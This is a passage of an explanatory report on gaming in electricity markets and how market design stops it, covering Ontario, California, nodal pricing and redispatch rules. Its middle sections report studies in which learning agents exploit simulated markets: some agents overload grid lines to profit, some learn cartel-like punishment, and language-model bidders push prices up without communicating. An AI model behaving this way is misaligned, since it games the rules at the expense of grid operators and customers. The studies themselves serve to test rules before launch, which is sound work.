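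### Repairing the rule or abolishing the payment

Ontario spent more than a decade repairing its congestion credits one defect at a time. By 2016, the panel believed that the operator had ended many of the worst problems, largely because the panel had pointed them out. Repairs can therefore work, at least where somebody keeps looking for new defects. But the panel still wanted to replace the two schedules, which the designers had meant to be temporary. The schedules made the market inefficient even when nobody was gaming it, and they were an obstacle to a proper day-ahead market.

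On 1 May 2025, Ontario replaced its two schedules with a single schedule and locational prices. This left no difference between schedules to pay for, which eliminated every method of inflating the congestion credit, including any that the panel had not discovered. The change came nine years after the official consultation began. The panel had warned that many participants might want to keep the extra income, and in November 2024 a group of gas generators formally challenged the new rules in NQS Generation Group's *Application for Review of Market Rules* (2024).

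CAISO could act much faster, and asked for its June 2011 changes to take effect the day after it filed them. This saved money, because the midnight strategy alone was costing over $100,000 a day for some units. But each change left the guarantee in place, and the bank looked for another way to trigger it.

Abolishing the guarantee would have been harder to justify than abolishing Ontario's congestion credits. Such credits compensate for a price that doesn't reflect the grid's limits, so they have no purpose once prices do. Ontario's reform ended the credits, but gas plants still have start-up costs whatever the price of electricity. For the same reason, California still had a make-whole payment after it switched to nodal pricing, and JPMorgan exploited it.

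Regulators can also keep the payment but make it less generous. In October 2013, FERC let CAISO lower the limit on stated costs from 200% to 150% of the estimate, according to Troutman Energy Report. For the Huntington Beach unit, a full guarantee at minimum output would bring in about $2,050 an hour above cost instead of $4,100. This halves the profit from any strategy that merely gets a plant scheduled at its minimum, whether or not the operator has discovered it. Honest owners with unusually high costs could lose money, but the same decision reduced that risk by letting owners include major maintenance in their estimates.

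Make-whole payments still cause trouble in California, now with batteries. In September 2022, CAISO asked for another rule change, to stop unwarranted payments to batteries that provided reserves. FERC later reached a settlement with the owners of two large batteries over their conduct in 2022 and 2023. When owners bid a battery for the next day, they can forecast how full it will be at midnight. FERC found that, on the days in question, these forecasts were too high by an average of 480 MWh for one battery (60% of what it could hold) and 426 MWh for the other (71%). The owners paid a $1 million penalty and returned $2,877,418, according to Certrec's *FERC Order Issued a Civil Penalty of $1,000,000 and Disgorgement of $2,877,418*. CAISO received the batteries' actual charge levels electronically, but the day-ahead market had already relied on the forecasts.

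## How learning agents discover the game

JPMorgan's traders read daily reports on how California's software had responded to their bids, and used them to choose their next bids. A learning agent also adjusts its bids based on past results, but it can do so without knowing why a bid was profitable. Researchers have been training such agents in simulated electricity markets for more than fifteen years. Several that were given profit as their only goal have found ways to make money from the correction, and one group of agents did so without placing any bids.

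### Nine loads at the end of a line

Wolgast and Nieße (2023), in *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look back on that experiment, which they ran with a colleague in 2021. It simulated a market for reactive power, which an alternating-current grid needs to keep its voltage within limits. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so the operator has to buy it near where it is needed. The simulated operator ran a rural network with 97 connection points. It had no equipment of its own to produce reactive power, so it bought it from generators every 15 minutes.

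The agent managed eight neighbouring points at the far end of one line. Nine generators there sold reactive power at a fixed price that the agent couldn't change. Its reward was those generators' profit minus a penalty for impossible instructions. It could control only the consumption of nine loads, comparable to cooling units or heat pumps, whose demand could shift by up to an hour and a half. Their average consumption had to stay the same. The loads made up about 12% of the network's load capacity, and the generators 4% of its generating capacity.

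The agent received the voltages at its own points, the state of its own loads and generators, their expected needs for the next quarter-hour, and the time of day, week and year, but it had no map of the grid.

The researchers trained fifteen agents separately on 200,000 simulated quarter-hours each, using the same algorithm but different random starting points. They then ran the agents on twelve weeks of data not used in training and compared the results with the same weeks under ordinary demand. All fifteen agents did better than ordinary demand, and the generators' profit rose by 323% on average. Line overloads, counted over every line and quarter-hour, rose from 3 to an average of about 2,216, and cases of low voltage rose from none to about 3,103.

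The agents produced these numbers by switching the loads to full power together, then turning them down to let them recover. Each surge lowered the voltage and used up the lines' capacity. The operator's software then ran an optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest purchase that will bring every voltage and line back within its limits. The software treated the limits as hard constraints, so the operator would pay any price to meet them as long as a solution existed. An agent could therefore reliably trigger a purchase by pushing the grid to a limit.

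Low voltage alone would have left the operator free to buy reactive power from generators further away, but full lines kept that power from getting through. Only the agent's own generators could then help, so the agent had created local market power for them, much as the northern company did by overselling. The agent's failed attempts support this explanation, since its profit did not jump when the loads surged but the lines stayed below their limits.

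Under the fixed price, generators also made more profit from a short, severe shortage than from a long, mild one that required the same total output. A generator producing *q* megavars (the unit of reactive power) received €500 × q² per hour and had costs of €250 × q², so doubling its output quadrupled its hourly profit.

Wolgast and Nieße describe the harm to the grid as a side effect, since the agent's only objective was profit. Its reward did not penalize overloads, and it learned on its own that they were useful.

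The simulation favoured the agent in several ways, so the 323% does not predict the size of the effect on any real grid. The researchers tripled all the loads in the network, which they called quite unrealistic, because the nine loads would otherwise have been too small to cause trouble. The software counted a line as overloaded at 60% of its capacity. The operator could respond only by buying reactive power, while a real operator might reconfigure its network or call the customer.

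The researchers also repeated the procedure with a second learning algorithm, in the same market and with the same incentive, but those agents did not do noticeably better than ordinary demand. A regulator who had tested only the second algorithm would have concluded that the market was safe.

### A reward that arrives one market later

An agent that bids in the day-ahead auction faces a different difficulty, because its gaming bid may lose money in the auction and the profit comes only later, in redispatch.

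Let *o₁* be what the agent can observe before the auction, *a₁* its offer and *r₁* its profit in the auction. After the auction it observes the outcome, *o₂*, makes a redispatch offer, *a₂*, and earns *r₂*. The value of an auction offer, if the agent cares about both markets equally, is

Q₁(o₁, a₁) = expected value of [r₁ + the highest Q₂(o₂, a₂)]

where *Q₂* is the expected redispatch profit. An offer is worth what it earns in the auction plus the most that the agent can make from the situation it leads to. The game enters through *o₂*, which depends on the auction offer.

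When the day-ahead price was €50, the northern plant with a fuel cost of €60 appeared to lose €10 on each MWh it sold. If the operator then let the plant buy the energy back for €20, the plant saved €60 of fuel and so gained €40. An agent rewarded only with *r₁* stays out of the auction, but one rewarded with *r₁ + r₂* should sell, because the total is €30.

The agent has to estimate the €40 figure itself. A common method, Q-learning, moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the line is full every time the agent tries the gaming bid, and each estimate moves halfway.

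| Attempt | Estimated value of buying back (€) | Estimated value of selling in the auction (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −5 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 35 | 11.25 |
| After many | 40 | 30 |

After the first attempt, the agent estimates that the game is worth less than staying out of the auction, which is worth zero. It will try the game again only if its algorithm makes it explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse. If the second attempt falls on a day without congestion, the plant has to run, and the estimate drops further.

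Most newer studies replace such tables with two neural networks. One estimates the value of an offer, and the other chooses the offer and learns by shifting its choices toward those with higher estimated value. The agent can then pick any price and quantity instead of choosing from a short list. Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Deep reinforcement learning for strategic bidding in electricity markets* that such a bidder earned significantly more than the best earlier methods, although they studied strategic bidding in general, not redispatch specifically.

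In *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*, Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues applied the same technique to a day-ahead auction followed by redispatch. Their learning agents, which represented gas and wind plants, sometimes did worse than simple plants that always offered their full capacity at cost. This happened because a gaming bid in their model earned less than an honest one until it was large enough to affect the congestion. Small steps towards gaming therefore reduced profit, and the algorithm reversed them before it reached the point where gaming became profitable. The researchers made the strategy easier to find by giving the agent a separate decision for each market, with the combined profit as the goal of both.

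This obstacle arises when the agent has to create the congestion itself. A plant behind a line that is already full wouldn't face it, because the first MWh it oversells is profitable.

### Companies that plan across both markets

If the game depends on the later reward reaching the earlier decision, cutting that link should stop it. *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in a simulated small network with ten companies, each managing the generators and demand of a group of households. The companies traded in a local day-ahead market. The network operator then bought "flexibility", as redispatch is called at this level, and a balancing market settled the remaining differences.

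Each company used two programs, one for the day-ahead market and one for flexibility. In the separate version, the day-ahead program's reward was the cost saving in its own market. In the linked version, its reward was the company's result across all markets. The program's only decision was how much of the company's generating capacity to withhold.

For that decision, the program received the hour, its company's net generation and the price of imported electricity. The flexibility program also received what the company had offered earlier and the balancing prices. Neither had a map of the grid or competitors' costs. During training, however, the neural networks that estimated the value of an offer could use every company's observations and bids. A real company wouldn't have its rivals' data, so the agents bid without inside information but had some during training.

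The researchers first gave the linked programs to only one company, which was large and had a good position in the network. The averages below cover twelve test weeks.

| Result per week (€) | Separate programs | Linked programs |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | −4.8 | −92.0 |
| Flexibility and balancing | 662.3 | 1,335.4 |
| Total | 657.5 | 1,243.4 |

The linked company gave up about €87 a week in the day-ahead market and gained €673 afterwards by withholding cheap generation and importing more expensive power. The southern plants in the earlier example did the same when they waited for the operator. In one week, the company sold 29.9 MWh of flexibility instead of 17.8 MWh. The average price barely changed, at €90.7 instead of €91.4 per MWh, though the highest price doubled to €766. Most of the extra income that week therefore came from selling more flexibility, because the operator had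 a larger problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues report the companies' profits but not the operator's total bill, though the operator was the only buyer of the additional 12 MWh.

When all ten companies used linked programs, their combined profit was 40.6% higher than with separate programs, so competition among gaming companies did not remove the gain. The gain was very uneven, with the large company's profit rising by about 120% while two others gained little.

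Location explains much of this. The researchers swapped the positions of some companies and trained them again. One company's gain from linking its programs rose from €463 to €12,593, while the large company's fell from about €10,000 to €3,000. These agents had learned to use local market power as well as foresight, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

The comparison also has no baseline of honest companies. Even with separate programs, a company could set its own flexibility price and exploit its location by charging as much as its position allowed. The 40.6% is only what foresight added to that exploitation, so the difference from honest offers would probably be larger.

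In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Energy Trading and Flexibility Services Provision*, Ye and co-authors had earlier trained agents to trade energy and sell flexibility in a similar pair of local markets. According to van der Holst and colleagues, the simulated agents in both Ye's and Zhang's studies learned increase-decrease gaming as the best strategy without data on other participants' networks and costs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agents in Ye's local markets cooperated as a community. Results from agents that bid for their common good are weaker evidence about competitors, who might undercut each other.

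### A monopoly under two payment rules

In slides for the same conference paper, Zobernig (2023) tests the payment rule directly by comparing what one agent, a monopolist in redispatch, learned under cost-based and market-based redispatch.

With cost-based redispatch, the agent made most of its profit in the day-ahead auction, where it sold as much as it could and bid close to the price of the most expensive accepted plant. With market-based redispatch, it offered less in the auction, at the price it expected to receive in redispatch. This increased the congestion, and most of its profit came from redispatch. The agent and the grid were the same in both cases, so the payment rule accounts for the difference.

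Hirth and Schlecht's model and Holmberg's proof both show that small plants can play the game. Zobernig concludes that gaming is a risk only where a company has market power, but his test can't establish that because it has a monopolist and no small plants.

Learning agents are more convincing if they reproduce an answer already found by another method. In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) therefore tested an agent on a six-point network for which Sarfati and Holmberg had calculated the equilibrium. Calculating the equilibrium requires full knowledge of the market, but the agent learned from experience. It was limited to the choices available to the plants in the equilibrium model, and it reached the same strategy and 99.8% of the equilibrium profit. Most of that profit came from the inc-dec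 game.

This is good evidence that an agent can find the game without anyone describing it, but the conditions were easy. Training repeated a single day about a thousand times, with no changes in weather or demand, so the agent could discover that a certain bid always worked.

The researchers then made the task much harder. They added two balancing markets, one before the auction and one after redispatch, and used a year of Austrian weather, demand and price data. The agent now received its available capacity, the prices of the last three days and a weather forecast. A bid in the first of the four markets could affect its options in the last.

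The chain of value estimates can in principle carry a reward back through any number of markets, but only if the agent's observations at each stage include everything from earlier stages that still matters. Zobernig and colleagues argue that standard designs leave some of it out. Their agent then settled on a compromise that was mediocre in every market. With the same total amount of training, it did considerably better when they trained it in steps, starting with the balancing markets, continuing with redispatch and then combining all four.

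The staged agent also learned when not to play the game. When wind or demand made congestion less profitable, the agent earned money from balancing instead. Simulations that offer an agent only two markets leave out this choice and may overstate how often it would play the game.

A final variation let the operator use reserved capacity for redispatch as well as balancing. This should have given the agent more opportunities, but its profit fell slightly and its bids became more cautious. The researchers think the link between a bid and its result became harder to trace. That could mean the design resists gaming, or that this agent wasn't good enough to game it.

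### Trying out California's rules

Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, used learning agents to test a rule California was about to introduce. Price worked for CAISO, and the three submitted the paper in October 2008, before the new nodal market opened. Nodal prices already account for bottlenecks, so their agents were not playing the inc-dec game. They wanted to know whether plants the grid couldn't do without would learn to overcharge, and whether the rule would stop them.

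Under the rule, CAISO's software calculates the schedules twice before it sets prices. The first calculation includes only the bottlenecks with enough competing plants behind them, and the second includes all of them. If a plant's output is higher in the second, the grid needs that plant in a place with little competition. The software then caps the plant's offer at its estimated cost plus 10%.

The simulation covered six months of 2004, with 23 power plants that used Q-learning to choose their bids. Each plant received the forecast demand in its zone and the price on the last day with similar demand, but not its rivals' bids. It could bid 0% to 16% above its cost and could also choose a price for reserves. The researchers compared the outcome with a market in which all plants bid at cost.

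| Increase over offers at cost | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments to plants | 9.7% | 2% |
| Total cost of generation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Profit of the largest plant | 47.9% | none |

The agents for two plants with 64% of the capacity in their area learned from prices alone to favour additions of 12% and 8% on a day with high demand. They avoided the maximum of 16% because two smaller plants would have taken some of their sales. With the rule in force, they favoured 8% and 4%.

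The reward affected what the plants learned as much as the algorithm did. Yu and colleagues also gave some plants to utilities that bought more electricity for their customers than the plants could produce. A high price raises such a utility's costs more than its revenue. These plants learned to bid low on days with high demand, whereas the same plants had learned to bid high on those days under independent owners.

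The rule worked by the standards of the test. But CAISO's new market lost far more to JPMorgan's pursuit of make-whole payments, which the test did not cover. The simulated plants could not bid below cost, so they could not have learned the bank's strategy however long they trained.

### Collusion or position?

Yu and colleagues call the behaviour of the two large plants implicit collusion. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a plant behind a full line can charge a lot without its rivals' cooperation.

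Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, developed tests to tell the two apart. They trained four generators in a seven-point network with nodal prices, under 18 combinations of demand, costs and line limits. The agents raised prices much further above the competitive level when the line limits were in force. The researchers then picked three cases that looked suitable for closer study and forced one agent to bid for its own immediate profit.

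In two of the cases, the other agents temporarily lowered their offers, reducing the deviating agent's profit, and then returned to their previous offers. Cartels punish members that deviate in the same way, but these agents could not communicate and had not been told to collude. In the third case, the other agents hardly reacted, and the researchers attribute the high prices to the grid's bottlenecks. Because the researchers chose cases that looked promising, the two-out-of-three result doesn't indicate how common collusion would be.

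The researchers also retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profits. The punishment disappeared, but the offers stayed generally high. So even in the two cases that looked like collusion, much of the price came from the agents' positions behind the bottlenecks, and a regulator who looked only at prices could not have separated the two problems.

### Bidders that read instructions

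Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can also place bids. The 2026 studies of such bidders cover pricing and collusion but not redispatch. They are still relevant because a language model doesn't have to discover everything by trial and error.

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten others. A household could always sell to the utility for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it for 20 cents, so both sides gained from any price in between. In theory, the price should settle at 15 cents. Each bidder used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before each of 100 rounds, the model received the bidder's role, the two utility prices, the bidder's recent bids and results, and an instruction to maximise the bidder's gains over future rounds.

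The price rose from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising at the end. Buyers accepted each increase because the alternative was to pay the utility 20 cents, and sellers took the successful trades as a sign that they could ask for more. The sellers' share of the gains from trade rose from 40% to 80%. Simple trial-and-error bidders reached 16.5 cents and stopped there.

The trial-and-error bidders needed about 40 rounds before they traded reliably, while the language model did so from the start. When the researchers raised both utility prices by 7 cents without further training, the language model adapted immediately, but the trial-and-error bidders did worse than random ones. This suggests that in redispatch, a language model that had read the market rules might propose overselling behind a bottleneck on its first day, without the losses that mislead an inexperienced learner. Lotfi and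 colleagues did not test that, and planning across two markets is a large step from asking for a slightly higher price.

An owner can also tell a language model not to exploit the market, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and co-authors in which language models quickly reached high prices without communicating, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium, almost down to cost. Using a different model, Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Simulated fines that reduced the expected profit from collusion brought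 prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random had the strongest effect.

Garra's results are preliminary, but they fit the rest of the evidence better. An instruction works only if the owner wants to give it, and a grid operator can't see the instructions behind the bids it receives. But the operator can change the payment, which affects every bidder regardless of its instructions.

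### Testing a rule before launch

A strategy that an agent finds in a simulation is profitable under the simulated rules. Whether it would be profitable in a real market depends on how closely the simulated rules, grid and competitors match the real ones. Mathematical models can sometimes prove more about the outcome. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers*, for example, proves that its version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. When several agents learn together in a simulation, however, Wolgast and Nieße note that there is no guarantee they will reach any equilibrium. Simulations are therefore better at finding a weakness than at predicting how much it will cost.

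They are also a poor guide to how soon real bidders would find it. The agents that controlled the nine loads trained for almost six years of simulated time, and Zhang's companies trained for 5,000 simulated weeks, or about 96 years. In a real market, each failed experiment costs money, and few companies would keep losing money for that long. But a company can train its agent on a model of the market first. Training can also be shorter, as with the Californian agents, which had short lists of options and needed only 184 days.

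An operator already knows its own grid and rules, and can run the experiment before any money is at stake. The test has to include retraining, because past bids, like those CAISO used to check its slowdown rule, don't change in response to a new rule and so can't show what owners would try next. Agents that learn under the draft rule from the start might show this. *Designing efficient local flexibility markets* takes this approach, with participants that know little about the network but learn to exploit their local monopolies.

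The Californian example suggests giving the agents every option that the real bidding form allows, including negative prices, inflated start-up costs and late changes to a plant's schedule. This makes the search much longer. One algorithm failed in the reactive power market, which is a reason to try several. If none finds an exploit, the rule may still be unsafe, but if one does, the operator can fix the rule before anyone is paid under it.

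Computing time limits how many rules an operator can test, because the simulation has to solve the whole grid at every step. Wolgast and Nieße replaced that calculation with a neural network that approximates it. Training took about a tenth of the time, and the agents performed slightly worse. When an operator is testing many draft rules, the faster training may justify the loss in performance, as long as the operator checks each discovery against the full calculation. An agent that looks for any source of profit could also learn to exploit the approximation's errors.

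## Redesigning the market so that the game stops paying

A learning agent that found the inc-dec game by pursuing profit should stop playing it once the profit disappears, so nobody has to detect the agent or prove its owner's intent. The profit from the game is (*P* − *R*) × *s*, where *P* is the day-ahead price, *R* is the redispatch price on the plant's side of the bottleneck, and *s* is the amount the plant sells in the auction. A market designer can bring *P* and *R* together, stop owners from influencing *R*, or restrict their choice of *s*.

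### A price for every point of the grid

Nodal pricing closes the gap between *P* and *R*. The auction calculates a price for each point on the grid and accounts for line limits, so most of its schedules already fit the grid. In the example with 1,100 MW of southern demand and a 500 MW line, the auction would accept 500 MW in the north at €20 and 600 MW in the south at €80. A northern plant with a fuel cost of €60 could sell only at €20, and it would gain nothing by buying back at the same price.

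At €80 per MWh, southern customers would pay €88,000 an hour, but the plants would receive only €58,000. The operator would collect the other €30,000, which comes from the price difference across the line. If the operator returned this money to customers, they would pay €58,000, compared with €118,000 when everyone plays the game. Northern plants would lose the €60,000 that customers save.

American electricity markets began with zones much like Europe's. Holmberg writes that all the deregulated ones have since moved to nodal pricing, largely to reduce the inc-dec game, so that roughly every city now has its own day-ahead price. PJM, which originally covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, encountered the game before California did, and California took much longer to act. According to the Hertie School, California opened its market in the late 1990s with two zones and market-based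 redispatch inside them. Regulators concluded as early as 1999 that this approach was flawed, but the state adopted nodal prices only in 2009, after gaming had contributed to the crisis of 2000–01.

Texas switched in December 2010, more than two years late. Reuters (2008) reported that the new system would have more than 4,000 pricing points and cost $660 million, over twice the early estimates. The consultancy CRA International still expected it to save consumers more than $5.6 billion over ten years. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost in about 14 months.

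The measured effects are smaller. *Quantifying the Benefits of Nodal Market Design in the Texas Electricity Market* estimates that the daily variable costs of thermal power plants fell by 3.9% for the same output. Zarnikau, Woo and Baldick (2014), in *Did the introduction of a nodal market structure impact wholesale electricity prices*, found that wholesale prices in Texas were about 2% lower than they would have been under the old zones. For California, Wolak (2011), in *Measuring the Benefits of Greater Spatial Granularity in Short-Term Pricing*, found that gas plants started up more often but cost less to run in total.

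It is hard to tell how much of this came from pricing by location. As Brehm and Zhang point out, Texas also switched from a market in which companies traded privately and scheduled their own plants to one in which the operator schedules them centrally. That change alone could have saved fuel.

Fuel savings are also a poor measure of gaming. The game in the example burned no extra fuel, so a study of operating costs would not show it. Climate Policy Initiative's *International Experiences of Nodal Pricing Implementation* (2011) lists reduced gaming among the benefits covered by CRA's study for Texas, but that study was a forecast. The best evidence that nodal pricing stops the inc-dec game is still the theory and Holmberg's observation that the game is now less of a problem in the United States.

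### Traders who close the gap

Nodal pricing can make arbitrage between the day-ahead and real-time markets useful. Suppose the day-ahead price at one point is €40 and traders expect a real-time price of €50. A trader without plants can buy in the day-ahead auction and sell back the next day. The extra buying raises the day-ahead price, leads the auction to schedule more plants, and narrows the gap between the two prices. Jha and Wolak found that opportunities for profitable arbitrage shrank after California admitted such traders, and that variable costs per MWh fell by 3.6% in hours of high demand.

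In a zonal market, the same behaviour does not correct the price, because the auction cannot account for the line being full. In the example, the gap between *P* and the northern redispatch price grew from €40 to €60 when the northern plants oversold.

### What nodal prices leave open

Nodal pricing removes a gap only if the auction accounts for whatever causes it. American day-ahead markets normally leave out voltage limits, so Holmberg thinks inc-dec gaming over them remains possible. The same applies to inertia, the energy stored in spinning turbines that steadies the grid's frequency after a fault. A wind farm and a gas plant at the same point get the same nodal price even when the operator needs the gas plant for its inertia.

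Some markets pay producers nodal prices but charge consumers an average price, because politicians prefer that customers in the same region pay the same. This creates a new difference between the producer and consumer prices at a given place, which a company that both produces and consumes there can exploit. Holmberg notes that the countries with this design have introduced rules against such arbitrage.

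Timing can create a gap too. If demand rises steeply between 6 pm and 7 pm, an hourly auction schedules enough power to meet the hour's average demand, and slow plants produce too much at the start. Their owners can sell at the hourly price and buy back the excess more cheaply. Holmberg estimates that this game can involve at most 5% of output, and expects it to shrink further as the EU moves from one-hour to 15-minute trading periods.

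Nodal pricing doesn't create competitors for an indispensable plant either, and it left California's make-whole payments open to JPMorgan.

### Smaller zones

Smaller zones apply the same idea with fewer prices. In the example, a border along the congested line would give the same result as nodal pricing. Holmberg finds that countries with several zones usually need less redispatch, and expects Germany, Poland, Spain and Great Britain to benefit from a split. The Belgian operator Elia and the German operator 50Hertz have proposed a milder version called dispatch hubs, which are tiny zones at a few critical places. The hubs could apply only to producers, so households would keep a common price.

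A new border helps only if the auction uses the line's real capacity. EU law requires grid operators to offer at least 70% of cross-border capacity to the day-ahead market, even when congestion inside a country leaves less available. Operators then have to undo some of the trade, and the game can reappear between zones, as Danish and German operators feared at their border. In Holmberg's model, small overstatements of capacity do little harm, but large ones can lead to inc-dec gaming. If operators had to overstate the capacity of a new border inside Germany, splitting the country into zones might accomplish much less than supporters expect.

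### Stronger lines, and Italy's sudden improvement

Grid upgrades reduce the amount of redispatch and can also narrow the price gap. If the line in the example could carry 650 MW instead of 500, the north would need to run some of its €60 plants, which would raise the buy-back price from €20 to €60. With everyone still playing the game, redispatch would fall from 500 to 350 MW, and the operator's bill would fall from €30,000 to €7,000 an hour. With a capacity just above 700 MW, the line would never fill up under these conditions, and the game would end.

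Italy seems to have experienced something similar. Holmberg reports that Italy's costs for redispatch and related measures fell 94%, from €1,055 million in 2021 to €63 million in 2022. European power prices were extremely high in 2022, which should have made redispatch more expensive.

Italy had made several changes at about the same time. It had installed equipment at critical points in the grid, including components that control voltage. It made more use of dynamic line rating, which lets a line carry more power in cold weather, and of switches that reroute power around a bottleneck. Better forecasting software helped the operator act in time. Italy had also redrawn its zones in 2021. Holmberg adds that lower redispatch volumes left less to gain from gaming, which would have reduced the volumes further.

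The new zones are unlikely to explain most of the fall, because costs were still above €1 billion in the year Italy introduced them. Recovery from the lockdown could have helped in 2021 but hardly explains 2022. The grid improvements are a better explanation, because voltage-control equipment replaces a service that had earned Italian owners premiums. The share of wind and solar power that Italy had to curtail also fell, from around 4% in 2020 to 1.6% in 2022, even though production rose slightly, which suggests the grid was carrying more power.

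Nobody appears to have measured how much of the saving came from less gaming. The drop is also steep enough that a change in what Italy reported as redispatch could explain part of it.

### Paying what the correction costs

Germany uses cost-based redispatch for conventional plants. Under this method, the gap between *P* and *R* remains, but owners cannot profit from it because each plant's *R* is its own fuel cost.

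On the honest day in the example, the operator collected €4,000 for turning down 200 MW at a single buy-back price of €20. Half of that output came from €60 plants. Under the cost-based rule, those plants pay €60 instead, so the operator collects €8,000. The extra €4,000 is the profit they previously made without producing anything. Since overselling no longer pays, offers stay honest and customers pay €74,000 in total.

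This is much less than the €118,000 they pay under the game, but more than the €58,000 under nodal pricing, because northern plants still receive the national price of €60, even for power the line can't carry.

The rule also gives investors little reason to avoid the north. A new plant with a fuel cost of €20 would earn €40 per MWh there even if the operator turned it down every day. With nodal prices it would earn nothing in the north and €60 in the south. Cost-based redispatch therefore stops rewarding investors for building a useless €60 plant but still rewards them for building a cheap plant in the north.

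The redesign depends on accurate cost estimates, but plant owners can gain from errors in them. Northern owners gain when the estimate is too low and southern owners when it is too high, so an auditor who knows the direction of the bottleneck knows which error to look for first.

To estimate a battery's costs, the operator would have to know the owner's plans. Suppose the owner charged the battery at €40 per MWh and expects to sell at €120 in the evening. If the operator orders it to discharge at 2 pm and pays only €40, the owner misses out on an expected profit of €80 per MWh. If the operator pays €120, it has to trust the forecast of an owner who gains from exaggerating it. Factories pose the same problem. Ehrhart and colleagues conclude that cost-based payment makes it nearly impossible for flexible consumers and storage to take part.

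Some countries mix the two methods. The Hertie School describes Ofgem's limit on the price of turning down as basically equivalent to cost-based redispatch, although Britain otherwise lets owners name their prices. Holmberg recommends market prices in general, with regulated payments for individual plants in hours when they have excessive market power or arbitrage opportunities. He would also make most owners keep the same redispatch prices all day, so they couldn't raise prices only in the hours when the operator depends on their plants. Storage and demand reductions would be exempt because their costs change from hour to hour.

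### Paying for readiness

Another way to include factories without rewarding the game might be to pay them for being available, whether or not the operator calls on them. A factory then earns nothing extra when it is called, so it should have no reason to make congestion worse. Ehrhart and colleagues modelled this idea, known as capacity-based redispatch, and found that it can fail completely, in work that began as a discussion paper at the German research institute ZEW.

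Suppose the north has too much power, so the operator wants northern factories to consume more. The day-ahead price is €60 per MWh. Factory A doesn't buy any electricity because it values a MWh at only €50, while Factory B values it at €70 and buys. To be available, a factory must stay idle until the operator calls, and must then buy electricity at €60. The operator calls each available factory one time in three.

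Factory A loses €10 when the operator calls, so it needs an availability payment of at least €3.33. This is the kind of factory the operator wants, because it adds consumption that would not have happened otherwise. Factory B would have made €10 by simply running. If it signs up, it runs only one time in three and loses €6.67 on average, so any payment above €6.67 will persuade it to stop buying in the auction and wait. In general, with *a* as the chance of a call and *v* as the value of a MWh to the factory, the lowest acceptable payment is

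a × (P − v) if *v* is below *P*

(1 − a) × (v − P) if *v* is above *P*

Suppose the operator needs 100 MW and contracts 300 MW, because it will call only a third of it. If the factories' values are spread evenly around the price, 200 MW of the contracts go to factories like A and 100 MW to factories like B. Because the factories like B have stopped consuming, the northern surplus grows by 100 MW. The operator pays for 300 MW of availability, but the 100 MW it calls only offsets the increase that the payment caused.

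More predictable calls make the selection worse. If the operator always calls, factory B gives up nothing by waiting and can offer its services for free, so it wins a contract before factory A does.

The exact cancellation depends on the even spread of values. The mechanism provides some net relief if there are more factories just below the price than just above it, and adds to the congestion if there are fewer. Ehrhart and colleagues also tried paying each factory its own bid, which leaves the expected result unchanged. Letting factories bid for a range of day-ahead prices instead of each price separately attracts some factories that are unavailable when the operator needs them. The underlying problem remains in all of these alternatives because the operator still can't tell the two kinds of factory apart.

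German grid operators already use a version of this mechanism, paying power plants abroad to stay out of the market and remain available for redispatch. The payment adds no supply if the plant would otherwise have sold its power, but it may be worthwhile if the plant would have closed. It is probably easier to judge from an old plant's accounts whether it would have closed than to judge the value of an hour's electricity from a factory's accounts.

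### Buying early and charging for location

An operator that expects to need southern plants could buy their output before the day-ahead auction, while slow plants still have time to start. Holmberg concludes that the operator would lose nothing, because it would save on redispatch.

In the example, the operator would buy 600 MW in the south at €80 and sell it in the auction. That would leave only 500 MW of demand for other plants. The northern owners would compete for it, and the day-ahead price would fall to €20. The operator would lose €36,000 an hour on the resale, compared with €30,000 for redispatch under the game. But customers' total payments would fall from €118,000 to €58,000, as they would under nodal pricing. An operator whose performance targets cover only its own costs might therefore reject a purchase that saves customers €60,000.

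Network charges that vary by location can have a similar effect. If northern plants had to pay €60 for each MWh they fed into the grid, a plant that turned down would save its fuel cost and the charge. The northern buy-back price would rise from €20 to €80, the same as the day-ahead price. However, the charge would have to fall to zero whenever the line had room, or it would keep cheap northern power out of the market for no reason. So Holmberg says such charges can only partly replace nodal pricing.

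### Connections without a guarantee

Governments want new wind and solar farms to connect quickly, often years before the lines to carry their power are ready. Great Britain has allowed this and pays such farms when it has to curtail them. Holmberg warns that market-based compensation encourages these farms to play arbitrage games.

EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, has proposed connecting new plants quickly but without firm access for up to five years. It would curtail these plants first and might pay them nothing. If a curtailed plant also has to give up what it earned in the auction, it in effect buys back its power at the price it sold for, so *P* equals *R* and overselling earns nothing.

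However, investors bear the risk of delays in building lines, over which they have little control. They will probably ask for higher subsidies in return, so customers could still pay some of the cost. The rule also applies only to new plants, so older ones behind the same bottleneck could continue as before.

### Limiting the connection the day before

Dutch grid operators offer large customers a contract that guarantees their full connection for 85% of the hours in a year. In the other 15%, the operator can reduce the connection if it gives notice the day before. In exchange, the customer pays lower network charges. So far the contract exists only for the national transmission grid. Van der Holst and colleagues simulated how it could affect gaming in a local network.

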